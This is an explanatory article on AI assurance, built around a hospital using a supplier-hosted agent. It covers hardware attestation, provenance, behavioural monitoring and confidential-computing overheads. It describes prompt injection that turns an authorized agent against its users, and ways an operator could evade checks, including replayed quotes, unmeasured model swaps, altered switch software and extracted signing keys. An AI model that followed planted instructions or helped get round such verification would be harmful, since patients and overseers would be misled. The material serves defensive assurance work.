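# Combining hardware attestation, behavioural monitoring and supply-chain provenance in AI assurance

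## What the three layers are meant to prove

An AI assurance stack is a set of technical checks that let an outsider verify which model a service runs, on what machine, under which safeguards, and what the service did. It combines three kinds of evidence. Hardware attestation is a statement about a machine's software and configuration, signed with a key held in the machine's hardware so that a remote party can check it. Provenance consists of signed records of who made a model or program, how, and from what. Behavioural monitoring means watching a running model's inputs, outputs, internal states or actions, and flagging or blocking some of them.

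"Assurance stack" is a descriptive term, not a standard. There is no agreed way to combine the three layers, and the published designs that combine them are mostly prototypes and draft specifications from 2025 and 2026. Some of the parts are much older. Hardware attestation, for example, has been researched for more than two decades.

### A hospital and its supplier

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to read and answer patients' letters. An AI agent is a model connected to software tools so it can act as well as write. This one can open a patient's record, draft a reply and send it. A supplier hosts the agent on servers that the hospital's staff never touch. Before signing the contract, the hospital tested one version of the model. The supplier promised to run that version behind a guardrail, a behavioural monitor that sits in the path of each request and can block or change it. This guardrail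 should stop any reply that contains another patient's data.

After the launch, the hospital can see letters go in and replies come out, but four things remain hidden from it, and each requires different evidence.

| What the hospital wants to know | Layer | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Which model is answering? | Hardware attestation | A signed fingerprint of the model loaded on the server |
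| Is it the version that the hospital tested? | Provenance | Signed records linking the tested version to particular files, for comparison with that fingerprint |
| Is the promised guardrail on? | Hardware attestation for its presence, behavioural monitoring for its effect | A signed fingerprint of the filtering program, and a record of what it blocked |
| What did the agent do with the records? | Behavioural monitoring | A log of the records opened and the messages sent |

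The guardrail needs two layers because a filter can be running and still miss what it should catch.

### Why one layer cannot stand in for another

Even when hardware evidence proves that a genuine server is running unaltered software and the approved model, the agent can still send one patient's record to another patient with a similar name. In *Who Governs the Machine?*, Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) distinguish attestation of the substrate (measured code on verified hardware) from attestation of behaviour, and call the gap between them an open problem. They argue that attesting to code amounts to attesting to behaviour when the code is fixed and deterministic. An agent's actions emerge from its reasoning about whatever it reads, so nobody can specify them in advance. The contrast slightly overstates what attestation proves about conventional software, which also has bugs that no fingerprint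 reveals. But the argument holds for agents, because an incoming letter can change what an agent sets out to do.

Attackers can exploit this by hiding instructions in data that an agent will read, which the agent then carries out with the full credentials of a legitimate user. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, call this threat the hijacked authorized agent and study it in scientific computing clusters. A letter to the hospital could hold such instructions as easily as a data file. Identity and permission checks would pass, and so would hardware attestation, because nobody has tampered with the model or the machine.

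Good behaviour is poor evidence of which model is running. If most letters concern appointments and repeat prescriptions, a cheaper model might answer a year's worth of them just as well as the approved one. The difference would show in the rare, difficult letters, which are the reason the hospital ran tests. A signed log does not prove which model is running either. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) examines action records, which are signed log entries that state what an agent did, under whose authority and with what result. The agent's own software writes and signs them, so, as Sokolov puts it, "the witness is also the suspect". If the supplier swaps the model or disables a safety filter, the entries can remain well-formed and correctly signed, because the signature proves only that the software held a certain key.

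Provenance has the opposite weakness. Signed records may establish that a named developer built version 3 and that the hospital's testers examined exactly those files, while the supplier's server has loaded version 2. But the hospital can do little with a hardware fingerprint without such records. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium that specifies security hardware, says in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) that a software fingerprint becomes meaningful only through a link to something real, such as an audit.

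Provenance also matters after something has gone wrong. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) gives the example of a tool description, the text from which a model learns what a tool does. Editing that text changes the agent's behaviour without changing the code or version number. To find out whether the model chose badly or someone tampered with the description or a software component, an investigator needs records of what the agent consisted of at the time. The paper acknowledges that its own run-time control system does not yet enforce provenance checks.

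### Hashes, signatures and quotes

The "fingerprint" in the hospital's table is a hash, a short number of fixed length that a mathematical function computes from a file of any size. Changing a single character of the file produces an unrelated hash, and if the function is sound, nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. Comparing hashes therefore shows whether two files are identical, but not how much they differ. A harmlessly recompressed model fails to match the original's hash, just as a sabotaged copy does.

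A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key uses it to sign some data. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the private key signed exactly that data, but not whether the data is true.

A measurement is a hash of a piece of software, configuration or data, recorded so that a change shows. Many computers keep measurements in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security component with its own registers. Software cannot simply write a value of its choice into the registers used for this purpose. It can only "extend" them, an operation that Poritz, Schunter and colleagues (2004), in *Property Attestation*, describe. With H for the hash function, m for the new measurement and ‖ for joining two values end to end, the rule is:

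new register value = H(old register value ‖ m)

Each value depends on the one before it, so the final value reflects every component the computer measured and the order in which it measured them. At start-up, the firmware measures the boot loader before handing over control, the boot loader does the same for the operating system, and the operating system can continue with applications. A malicious program's measurement is therefore in the register before the program runs. The program can add further measurements afterwards, but it cannot remove its own without restarting the machine. Everyone must trust the first piece of firmware, because there is no earlier component to measure it.

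To prove its state to an outsider, the machine sends a quote, which is a set of measurements signed with a key that the hardware protects. An old quote would still carry a valid signature, so a dishonest supplier could save one from when the machine was in an acceptable state and send it again later. To prevent this, the checker sends a nonce, a random number used once, with its request. The hardware signs the nonce together with the measurements, so a replayed quote fails because it contains the wrong number. A correct nonce proves that the quote was signed recently, but the measurements in it may be much older. For example, a server that last started in March can sign its March measurements in October.

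The quote covers only what someone chose to measure. A standard start-up sequence measures firmware and the operating system. As Sokolov points out, attesting to a model version requires the operator to measure the model file as well, and not all deployments do so. Even a flawless quote doesn't answer the hospital's first question if it leaves out the model.

The hospital is also worried because the supplier controls the machine. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor, or a virtual machine, that the hardware isolates from the operator and can attest to. A TPM records what started, and a TEE also keeps the operator from reading or altering the program's memory while it runs. Even with a TEE, the evidence is about the code. *AI Identity* (2026) distinguishes attesting that specific code is running in a trusted environment from attesting that a specific model produced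 a specific output. The hospital would like the second kind of attestation for every letter.

### Who checks the evidence

In January 2023 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, published a common vocabulary for these exchanges. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, also known as RFC 9334, divide the work among several roles, which fit the hospital's case as follows:

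- The attester produces evidence about its own state. Here it is the supplier's server.
- The verifier appraises the evidence and issues a signed result. The hospital might hire a specialist firm for this.
- The relying party acts on the result. This is the hospital, which decides whether to hand over its letters.
- The endorser, typically a manufacturer, vouches for the hardware's ability to measure and sign. Here it is the chip maker.
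- The reference value provider supplies the reference values, meaning the measurements that approved components should produce. For the model, this could be its developer.

In a typical exchange, the verifier sends a nonce and the server returns a quote. The verifier uses the chip maker's endorsement to confirm that the signing key belongs to genuine hardware, checks the nonce, compares the measurements with the reference values, and signs a result. The hospital then makes a separate decision by applying its own policy to that result. For example, if the verifier reports genuine hardware with outdated firmware, one hospital might accept this and another might not. Birkholz and colleagues describe two routes for the messages. In the "passport" model, the server collects the result and presents it to the hospital. In the "background-check" model, the hospital receives the raw evidence and forwards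 it to the verifier.

An endorsement can establish that a machine is a sound product of a certain manufacturer, but Birkholz and colleagues warn against treating that alone as permission to connect to a network. A company may want to admit only the laptops it owns, even if other laptops of the same make are healthy.

The architecture also lets one organisation hold several roles, which the hospital should be careful about. If the supplier runs the server, operates the verifier and publishes the reference values, the exchange still follows the RATS pattern, but the hospital is again relying on the supplier's word. Sokolov regards the separation of the verifier from the other parties as what a self-written log lacks. RFC 9334 partly addresses this problem by allowing a relying party to demand attestation evidence from the verifier itself before accepting its results. Someone must also act when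 a check fails. The Trusted Computing Group notes that a verifier has no effect on security if it only records its findings where nobody reads them.

The IETF classes RFC 9334 as informational, outside its standards track, though people often call it the internet standard for remote attestation. It defines roles and messages but leaves the protocol to others, so two products can both follow it and still be unable to exchange evidence. In one of its examples, which is close to the hospital's situation, a healthcare system refuses to send electronic records to a machine not known to be in a good state. Its machine-learning example instead protects a manufacturer's model from customers who might try to inspect it.

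### From boot checks to confidential computing

Attestation grew out of efforts to detect altered software at start-up. Under "secure boot", a computer checks each component and halts if one fails. Under "trusted boot", it records measurements and leaves a remote party to judge them. In *Design and Implementation of a TCG-based Integrity Measurement Architecture*, Sailer, Zhang and colleagues at IBM (2004) chose trusted boot because no single rule for halting would suit every remote party's requirements. The Trusted Computing Group's specifications at that time stopped at the boot loader. Sailer and colleagues extended measurement to applications by modifying Linux to measure programs, libraries and kernel modules as they loaded. A workstation accumulated no more than about 500 measurements and a typical web server about 250, few enough for a remote party to check.

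Their method had trouble with data. Hashing the customer requests a web server receives, or the orders it reads from a database, is useless because nobody can say in advance what the right values are. Patients' letters are the same kind of data.

Two other proposals from the same year were meant to attest to more than program hashes. In *Semantic Remote Attestation*, Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004) objected that a remote party wants assurance about how a program behaves but is told only which program is running. They also pointed out that a program with n optional patches has up to 2ⁿ possible versions, even ignoring installation order, which is too many for a list of approved hashes to cover. They proposed a trusted virtual machine that runs the program, analyses its code, monitors its execution and attests to properties such as a ban on arbitrary network connections. They built a prototype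 and two small applications. Poritz and colleagues proposed an intermediary that translates measurements into certified security properties, so that the remote party learns that a machine meets a requirement without learning everything installed on it.

Both ideas shift trust to another component or party. The virtual machine of Haldar and colleagues still needs an ordinary hash-based attestation, and the intermediary of Poritz and colleagues depends on whoever certifies the properties. Neither idea carries over easily to a language model. Haldar and colleagues relied on structure in the program code, such as types and class hierarchies, from which an analyser can derive what a program may do, but the billions of numbers in a neural network have no comparable structure.

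Research on attesting to run-time behaviour has continued but remains experimental. In *Layered Attestation of a Cross Domain System*, Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues (2025) describe their work as an experiment in run-time attestation. The requester specifies the information it needs and supplies a nonce, and the target measures its operating system and applications. An appraiser then judges the applications' behaviour and the trustworthiness of the underlying infrastructure.

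Commercial interest has moved to confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory during processing and uses attestation to show customers what environment their data will enter. AI complicates this because most of the computation runs on accelerators such as graphics processors, outside the central processor where trusted execution environments (TEEs) began. The Trusted Computing Group reports that newer accelerators support encrypted links that end inside the protected virtual machine, so customers no longer have to trust the host operating system. It also warns that side channels, such as subtle leaks that a malicious host can observe, remain a risk.

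## How an AI server proves its state

Evidence about an AI server must cover both the central processor (CPU), which runs the operating system and receives requests, and the graphics processors (GPUs), which run the model. Both handle the hospital's letters in readable form. The supplier produces most of this evidence before the first letter arrives.

### Measuring the software as it starts

To offer such evidence, the supplier runs the agent in a confidential virtual machine, a trusted execution environment (TEE) that covers a whole virtual computer. The CPU encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the supplier's software never holds. This encryption also makes the letters harder to monitor for misuse. Intel's version is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Ordinary AI software runs in either with little or no change. But customers must trust the entire operating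 system inside the virtual machine, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025). Intel's older design, which protects single programs, needs only a minimal operating system.

When the virtual machine starts, the CPU measures its firmware. The chain of measurements then continues as on an ordinary computer and can extend to the program that serves the model. Each measurement updates a register by the rule given earlier:

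new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

A toy hash function shows the effect with numbers small enough to work by hand. In this example, every measurement is a two-digit number, ‖ writes two numbers side by side, and H takes the remainder after division by 97. The register starts at 00. The approved measurements are 23 for the firmware, 58 for the operating system and 41 for the serving program. In the right-hand column, someone has altered the operating system, changing its measurement to 59.

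| Component | Approved software | Altered operating system |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 0023 → 23 | 0023 → 23 |
| Operating system | 2358 → 30 | 2359 → 31 |
| Serving program | 3041 → 34 | 3141 → 37 |

The serving program is the same in both columns, but the final value changes from 34 to 37 because the register already held a different number when the program was measured. Swapping the first two measurements of the approved components would change their final value to 50.

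The toy function has a weakness that a real hash must not have. An attacker who altered the operating system could also write a serving program whose measurement is 38. Since 3138 leaves a remainder of 34, the register would end at the approved value.

The register values must then reach the verifier in signed form. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works on Intel hardware. The virtual machine requests a report from the TDX module, a component of the host. It passes the report to the Quoting Enclave, a separate protected program outside the virtual machine, which signs it with an attestation key. An Intel-certified key has signed that attestation key, so the verifier can trace the signature on the resulting quote back to Intel. SEV-SNP works similarly, with a report signed by the CPU and certificates from AMD.

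### Adding the GPU's report

The CPU's quote describes the virtual machine but not the GPU attached to it. If that GPU were an impostor, or had its confidential mode switched off, it could expose the letters even though the quote was perfect. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs therefore produce a report of their own, which the verifier checks in these steps:

1. While starting up, the GPU creates an attestation key and signs its public half with a permanent identity key. NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into each chip during manufacture and says that software never has access to it.
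2. Software in the virtual machine sends the GPU a nonce. The GPU returns its measurements and the nonce, signed with the attestation key.
3. The verifier follows the chain of certificates from the attestation key back to NVIDIA. It also asks NVIDIA's online service whether the company has revoked any of them.
4. The verifier reads the driver and firmware versions from the report, fetches NVIDIA's reference values for those versions and compares them with the measurements. A single mismatch fails the check.

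NVIDIA has several roles in this exchange. It makes the chip, publishes the reference values, runs the revocation service and offers a verification service. A hospital can hire a different verifier, but that verifier still depends on NVIDIA's certificates and reference values.

Two valid reports don't show that the GPU in one is attached to the virtual machine in the other. Software covered by the CPU's quote provides that link. In Schambach and colleagues' system, the measured operating system contains a module that requests the GPU's attestation, and the virtual machine submits both reports to one service. The CPU and GPU also agree on a shared key and use it to encrypt their traffic over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its add-on devices. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that on servers combining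 TDX with NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs, the GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation chain validates.

Schambach and colleagues collected and checked both reports in an average of 1.16 seconds over 100 runs. The verifier ran on the same machine, so this figure includes no network delay. The team also skipped verifying the quotes, because Intel's library could not verify those from their pre-production system, and skipped any GPU measurements the verifier did not recognise. A complete attestation could take longer, but NVIDIA says it typically happens once, at start-up, and adds no time to each request.

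### Several GPUs on one server

Large models need several GPUs, which exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. In a server with eight GPUs, switches route this traffic. The supplier may want to give the hospital two GPUs and rent the other six to someone else, but only one of the two latest generations of hardware allows this in confidential mode.

On the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, NVIDIA dealt with this by assigning the whole group of connected GPUs to a single customer. Yin and Wang (2026) explain in *The Serialized Bridge* that this mode, called Protected PCIe, treats the connections as private because no other customer uses them. The hospital would have to rent all eight GPUs even if its model fitted on two.

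Blackwell GPUs such as the B200 and B300 can encrypt NVLink traffic, and the supplier can divide a B300 server into confidential groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs. Yin and Wang ran two customers' virtual machines side by side with two GPUs each, and each machine could see only its own pair. Data moved between the GPUs in a pair at 510 gigabytes per second. A software fault on the host prevented them from running computations across all eight GPUs in a confidential group. Sharing a server also makes customers depend on the supplier's software, which programs the switches but is not covered by the evidence customers receive.

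### Releasing the model's key

Attestation-gated key release keeps a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, encrypted until the machine passes attestation. A failed check automatically leaves the supplier with only an encrypted file. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a reference design in which an agent program inside the virtual machine sends its evidence to an external key broker. The broker releases the decryption key into the protected memory only if the evidence passes.

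Most clusters handle secrets differently. Many run on Kubernetes, software that distributes programs across machines, where a program gets secrets by presenting an identity. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* points out that the usual arrangement trusts the Kubernetes control plane. The supplier's administrators run that control plane, and the model's owner wants to keep them away from the weights.

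The same administrators may be able to get into the confidential virtual machine without breaking its encryption. Schambach and colleagues note that someone with full Kubernetes privileges can open a command session inside it as its most powerful user. They therefore release keys to the application instead of the virtual machine. A module in the operating system measures the running application and signs the result, and the key service checks this second quote before sending any keys. The extra check took about 0.015 seconds. They also disable the functions that let an administrator dump the application's memory.

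Key release helps the hospital because the approved model becomes unavailable if the supplier changes the serving software without permission. However, it does not force the supplier to use that model. A server could run a cheaper, unencrypted model unless the measured software loads only the approved one. NVIDIA also lists risks that its design does not address, including flaws in the application and an operator shutting down the service.

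### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, published a developer preview of the Weight Custody Manifest, a proposed open format for stating the conditions of release. It is meant for model builders whose customers insist on running the model on their own infrastructure. Imran Siddique of OPAQUE explains the mechanism in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*.

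The manifest identifies the weights, lists the approved measurements of the serving software, and specifies the required hardware evidence. The builder and the custodian, who operates the key broker, both sign it. The broker then holds a fixed copy of the manifest's identifier so that a requester cannot substitute a different manifest that also has valid signatures.

To obtain the model key, the serving program requests a single-use challenge from the broker. It creates a temporary key pair and includes the public key and the challenge in its attestation. The broker checks the certificates, revocation status, measurements and freshness, then encrypts the model key so that only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. An attacker who forwards another machine's attestation therefore cannot decrypt the model key they receive.

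Siddique ran a small example with one approved serving program and one modified version. The broker released the key to the first and refused the second because its measurement was not on the approved list. The serving program must also renew its permission at agreed intervals. If it does not, it must stop serving and wipe its copy of the key. Siddique warns that a status change in the reference code does not prove that a real machine has erased the key from its memory.

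The public evidence for this covers only the software logic. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* reports that the specification comes with 91 checks, in four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10. All of them pass, but they run on synthetic evidence with made-up certificate roots and skip the cryptographic verification of GPU reports. The introductory demonstration runs the broker and the serving program in one ordinary process with a placeholder key. Siddique calls the checks a self-test, not independent certification.

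OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers at two cloud providers. Nobody outside the company appears to have confirmed those runs. Even on real hardware, the broker could not tell whether an attacker had extracted a signing key from a chip.

### What confidential mode costs

Once the model has loaded, the main drawback of confidential operation is slower service. Throughput is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) a server produces per second. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested two models on a cloud server. The table shows their results alongside those of three other teams and NVIDIA. All five used Intel TDX and compared confidential with normal operation.

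| Source | GPUs | Model and load | Throughput | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests per second | 15.0% lower | First token 21.8% later |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests per second | 17.5% lower | First token 27.8% later |
| Schambach and colleagues | 1 H200 | Llama-3.1-8B, batches of 1 to 64 | 35.0–62.8% "overhead" | 35.2–73.9% longer between tokens |
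| Yin and Wang | 1 B300 | Qwen3.6-27B, 128 requests at once, default settings | 21.5% lower | 31.6% longer per token |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen3-8B, 64 requests at once, unpatched software | 38.9% lower | First token 58% later, 51% longer per token |
| Asad and Grunseid | 4 B200 | MiniMax-M2.7, 32 requests at once, tuned software | 1.5% lower | Not given for this test |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 | The same | About 3% lower | Not given for this test |
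| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B, 4 to 256 requests at once | 1.0–7.5% lower | 0.9–8.1% worse per token |

Wang and colleagues report throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%, but they divide by the lower throughput measured in confidential mode. The table instead gives the loss from normal performance. Schambach and colleagues may have done something similar, as their 62.8% is probably not a loss from normal performance either. If the time between tokens grows by at most 74%, throughput should fall by no more than about 43%.

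NVIDIA advertises performance of "up to 98%" of normal, but in its own results only two of fourteen combinations of load and prompt length reach 98%. The average loss is 3.9%, so about 96% would be a fairer summary. NVIDIA also used serving software modified for confidential mode, and its table omits the time to the first token, where Wang and colleagues found the largest slowdown.

The other results don't settle whether NVIDIA's figure holds in general, because the performance loss depends heavily on the software. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of about 39% on one GPU with an unmodified serving program. With a patched version and a different model, the difference on one GPU was too small to distinguish from noise at loads of up to 32 requests. Results also vary on the older H100, where Chrapek and colleagues found losses of only 4–8% in 2025, well below those Wang and colleagues found.

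Several of these teams have a commercial interest in the result, though none belongs to NVIDIA. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and Yin and Wang work for Phala; both companies sell confidential computing. The ENCLAVEX team includes staff of Scontain, whose software the system uses. Most of Yin and Wang's figures come from single runs, whereas Asad and Grunseid repeated their main test five times in each mode. A hospital's supplier would do best to follow Wang and colleagues' suggestion to reserve 15–25% extra capacity on a similar single-H100 server and then test with real traffic.

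### Why transfers and small jobs suffer most

The GPU's arithmetic hardly slows down. On a B300, Yin and Wang measured large matrix multiplications, which make up most of a model's work, at 99.8% of normal speed. A hardware firewall protects the GPU's own memory, so the GPU doesn't have to encrypt each byte it reads there. The slowdown occurs when data or commands cross between the CPU and the GPU.

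A GPU can normally fetch data directly from the computer's memory, but it cannot read the private memory of a confidential virtual machine. The driver therefore encrypts the data and copies it through a shared staging area. In the same B300 tests, sustained transfer speed to the GPU fell from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second.

Small jobs suffer because each command carries a fixed extra cost, however little work it starts. Asad and Grunseid found that sending one command took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. They estimate the added time for each step of text generation as:

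added time per step ≈ number of commands × 12 microseconds

With a 9-billion-parameter model serving eight requests together, the software sent about 185 commands per step. The formula predicts roughly 2.2 milliseconds of added time, and the measured step grew by 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79. A larger batch involves more arithmetic per step but about the same number of commands, so the relative slowdown shrinks. The software can also record a sequence of commands and launch it as a single command. In a synthetic test, this cut the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

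Yin and Wang explain the slowdown they studied differently, attributing nearly all of it to small copies for which the software reserved fresh memory each time. Such a copy took 32 microseconds normally and 1,389 in confidential mode. The time taken to launch commands explained little of the slowdown. The teams used different models and software versions, so both explanations may be right for their own cases. Both teams agree that the slowdown comes from the path between CPU and GPU.

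Confidential mode also forces serving software to wait while each step's results are copied back to the CPU. Normally, the GPU starts the next step during the copy. Asad and Grunseid trace their 34–39% losses to this waiting, which they largely removed by moving the copy to a separate thread. Yin and Wang found the same problem and switched off the overlap on the B300. This raised throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, compared with 4,522 in normal mode.

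In a server with several GPUs, encrypting the traffic between them reduces performance further. Asad and Grunseid measured a 10–18% loss in NVLink bandwidth. The GPUs exchange a lot of data while processing a prompt and much less for each token of the answer, so a long answer spreads the initial delay over more tokens. On eight B200s, throughput fell by 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens but only about 1–4% for answers of 2,048. The hospital's replies to patients are short, so its loss would be nearer the higher figure. Training requires constant exchange between GPUs, and each step took 11–13% longer, or 24% longer with 8-bit numbers.

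Bulk transfers matter most when a server starts or moves stored data back to the GPU. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 59-gibibyte model with the default software, but cut this to 8.4 seconds by preparing several encrypted channels in advance and using them in parallel. In another test, the server had to restore saved working data for earlier text before it could answer. The wait for the first token rose from 405 to 935 milliseconds, then fell to 413 when they switched off the overlap between steps. A newer industry protocol, TDISP, would let a GPU exchange data directly with a confidential virtual machine, without the staging area, but Asad and Grunseid report that the necessary hardware and driver support is not yet available for the type of server they tested.

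## What a valid hardware quote leaves unproven

Even if the supplier's server passes every check, the hospital could still be wrong about what handles its letters. A quote covers only what was measured, usually at launch, and its signature proves only that the signer held a certain key.

### Software outside the measurements

Fabric Manager, the switch software on shared Blackwell servers, is a recent example. It runs on the host, sets up the groups of GPUs, and programs the routing tables that determine where traffic between them can go. According to Yin and Wang, a customer on a B300 server can verify the quote for its virtual machine and the report from each of its GPUs. From inside the virtual machine, the customer can also see which GPUs it has and whether their links appear healthy. The customer cannot verify which version of Fabric Manager the host ran, how the supplier configured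 it, or what the routing tables contain.

A supplier could therefore run an altered Fabric Manager without changing any measurement the hospital receives. It is unclear how much damage this could do. The GPUs encrypt the traffic between them, so data sent to the wrong place should be unreadable there, but Yin and Wang did not test a malicious host. An ordinary fault, stale data in Fabric Manager, did block their eight-GPU test.

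A hospital whose model fits on one GPU can avoid the problem by renting a single-GPU machine without these links. For larger models, Yin and Wang suggest moving Fabric Manager into an attestable virtual machine and signing the routing tables, but customers cannot yet ask for either.

Cloud hosts can add unfamiliar layers of software beneath the customer's operating system. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post whose author works at Ritual, a company building a network on trusted execution environments (TEEs), describes how this works on Microsoft's Azure. The Intel quote measures Microsoft's layer, and measurements of the customer's system come from a virtual TPM that this layer manages. The hospital would therefore have direct evidence about Microsoft's software but only indirect evidence about its supplier's.

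The most important thing a valid quote might not cover is the model's weights. Nobody appears to have published a count of deployments that measure them, so the hospital shouldn't assume that its supplier does. Sokolov tested model measurement on an emulated TPM, but recorded a stand-in value instead of hashing a real file. The check failed, as intended, when Sokolov substituted another value.

The supplier could close this gap in two ways. Measured software could hash the weights before loading them and add the result to a register. Or the serving program could contain the approved hash and refuse to load any file that doesn't match, so that the program's measurement covers the model indirectly. The second method works only if someone the hospital trusts has read the program and confirmed that it rejects other files.

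### Changes after launch

The simplest way to deal with an outdated quote is to keep asking for new ones. Sokolov names Keylime, a system that continually compares TPM quotes with reference values. If the operating system measures each program as it loads, a program that starts between two checks will show up in the next quote. But with a check every ten minutes, an unapproved program could read letters for almost ten minutes before the hospital found out.

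Repeated quotes don't detect an attacker who takes over a program that is already running. A malformed input can make a faulty program overwrite part of its own memory and then execute its existing instructions in the wrong order. The program's hash stays the same because its file hasn't changed.

Control-flow attestation is meant to catch this. Before deployment, a tool divides the program into basic blocks, which are short runs of instructions with no branches inside them, and draws a graph of the permitted moves between blocks. The running program leaves a trace of the blocks it enters. A verifier compares the trace with the graph and flags any move not in the graph.

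Researchers have studied this method on CPUs for about a decade. Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *WarpGuard*, extend it to programs that use a GPU as well. Most of the team works at NVIDIA. Their design covers five kinds of attack:

| Attack | How the verifier would notice |
|---|---|
| Hijacking the CPU program | Its path leaves the CPU graph |
| Hijacking a GPU program | Its path leaves that program's graph |
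| Altering a GPU program before it starts | Its hash matches no approved program |
| Starting the wrong approved GPU program | Its hash is not the one allowed at that point in the CPU program |
| Changing how many GPU threads run | The launch settings break the policy for that point |

Separate checks of the CPU and GPU are not enough to catch the fourth attack. In WarpGuard's example, a robot has several approved vision models, and an attacker makes it run one that usually reports no obstacle. Both processors follow permitted paths and every program is intact. WarpGuard therefore records which instruction in the CPU program launched each GPU program, and the verifier looks up which GPU programs that instruction may launch.

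GPUs run thousands of threads at once, so a separate trace for each would be unmanageable. NVIDIA GPUs run threads in groups of 32, called warps, which normally execute the same instruction together. WarpGuard writes one 16-byte record for the whole warp. If threads in a warp take different branches, the GPU runs the branches one after another and WarpGuard writes a record for each.

Lindenmeier and colleagues tested the design on a small NVIDIA board for robots and other devices. They reproduced a published attack that diverts a GPU program into a function it should never call. Every block in the trace belonged to the approved program, but the verifier caught the attack because the jump into that function was missing from the graph. They argue that the design would work against the last three attacks in the table, but report no tests of them.

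Tracing makes programs much slower. On eight image-processing models, tracing every basic block on both processors slowed the work by a factor of 15.5 to 120. Recording only the start of each GPU function reduced the factor to between 1.9 and 6.9. ResNet-50, an image classifier, handled 82.1 queries per second with the coarser tracing and 20.5 with the finer. In smaller tests, tracing the CPU alone slowed programs by up to about five times. The team calls these overheads moderate and suitable for small devices, but even a factor of 1.9 would nearly halve the capacity of the hospital's server.

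Most of the slowdown comes from the general-purpose tools that insert the tracing code. CPUs have built-in tracing hardware that can reduce the slowdown to below 5%, but NVIDIA's GPUs have no publicly available equivalent.

The prototype is also unfinished. Its verifier receives the CPU traces but does not check them, and a person has to compare the launch records with the policy. A hijacked GPU program might tamper with its own trace, because the trace is stored in memory the program can access. The design trusts the operating system and drivers, and it cannot yet handle GPU code that frameworks such as PyTorch generate at run time. Even perfect tracing would not reveal a model that obeys instructions hidden in a letter it reads, because the model would still run its approved code in the approved order.

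### Sampling the model while it runs

Another approach is to keep checking the model itself. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes such a check for phones and similar devices, whose TEEs are too small to hold a language model. The model runs in ordinary memory, and the TEE regularly inspects a few of its layers (the network's successive stages of computation).

The check uses watermarks instead of hashes. Before shipping the device, its maker adjusts each layer slightly so that certain secret inputs produce outputs containing a hidden pattern of bits, about 20 per layer on average. During use, the TEE picks layers at random, copies them into its protected memory and runs the secret inputs through them. If any bit is wrong, the TEE stops the model.

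Suppose the model has L layers, an attacker has altered t of them, and the TEE checks k in each round. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n, the chance that the attacker escapes r rounds is:

chance of escape = [C(L − t, k) / C(L, k)]ʳ

Zhang and colleagues calculate an attacker's chance of escaping detection when four of a model's 36 layers are altered and each round checks four layers. The chance is 0.61 for one round. With a round after every 100 tokens, a 1,000-token conversation has ten rounds, and the chance of escaping all of them falls to about 0.007.

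The result depends heavily on how much the attacker changes and how much text the model writes. By the same formula, an attacker who alters a single layer escapes detection over ten rounds with probability 0.31. With four altered layers, the chance of escaping detection during a 200-token reply is 0.37, although further replies add more checks.

Sampling adds little overhead compared with control-flow tracing. It increased the time per token by 8–9% on average, whereas running the entire model inside the TEE increased it by 473–626%. When the team retrained four layers of one model, all four failed the check. However, a watermark cannot replace a hash for checking whether two models are identical, because a change small enough to leave the hidden bits intact would pass.

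The hospital also has the opposite problem from the one AttestLLM (Zhang et al.) addresses. AttestLLM is meant to protect a device maker from resellers who install unauthorised models, and it assumes a trustworthy operating system. Because the hospital's supplier controls the operating system, a server version would have to work without that assumption, and someone other than the supplier would have to hold the secret inputs.

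### Stolen keys and the limits of vendors' promises

A valid quote doesn't prove that the genuine chip produced it, because an attacker who has extracted the signing key can sign whatever measurements they choose. Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks that compromise the protection of recent Intel and AMD server processors. SecurityWeek quotes them as saying that this also breaks NVIDIA's GPU attestation, which relies on the CPU's confidential virtual machine.

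The chip makers do not promise to prevent such physical attacks. *TEE.fail* (2025) reports that Intel said they remained out of scope despite the latest research. *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) reports that AMD said it planned no mitigations for the same reason. This matters to the hospital because its supplier, or the company that houses the supplier's servers, has physical access to the machines.

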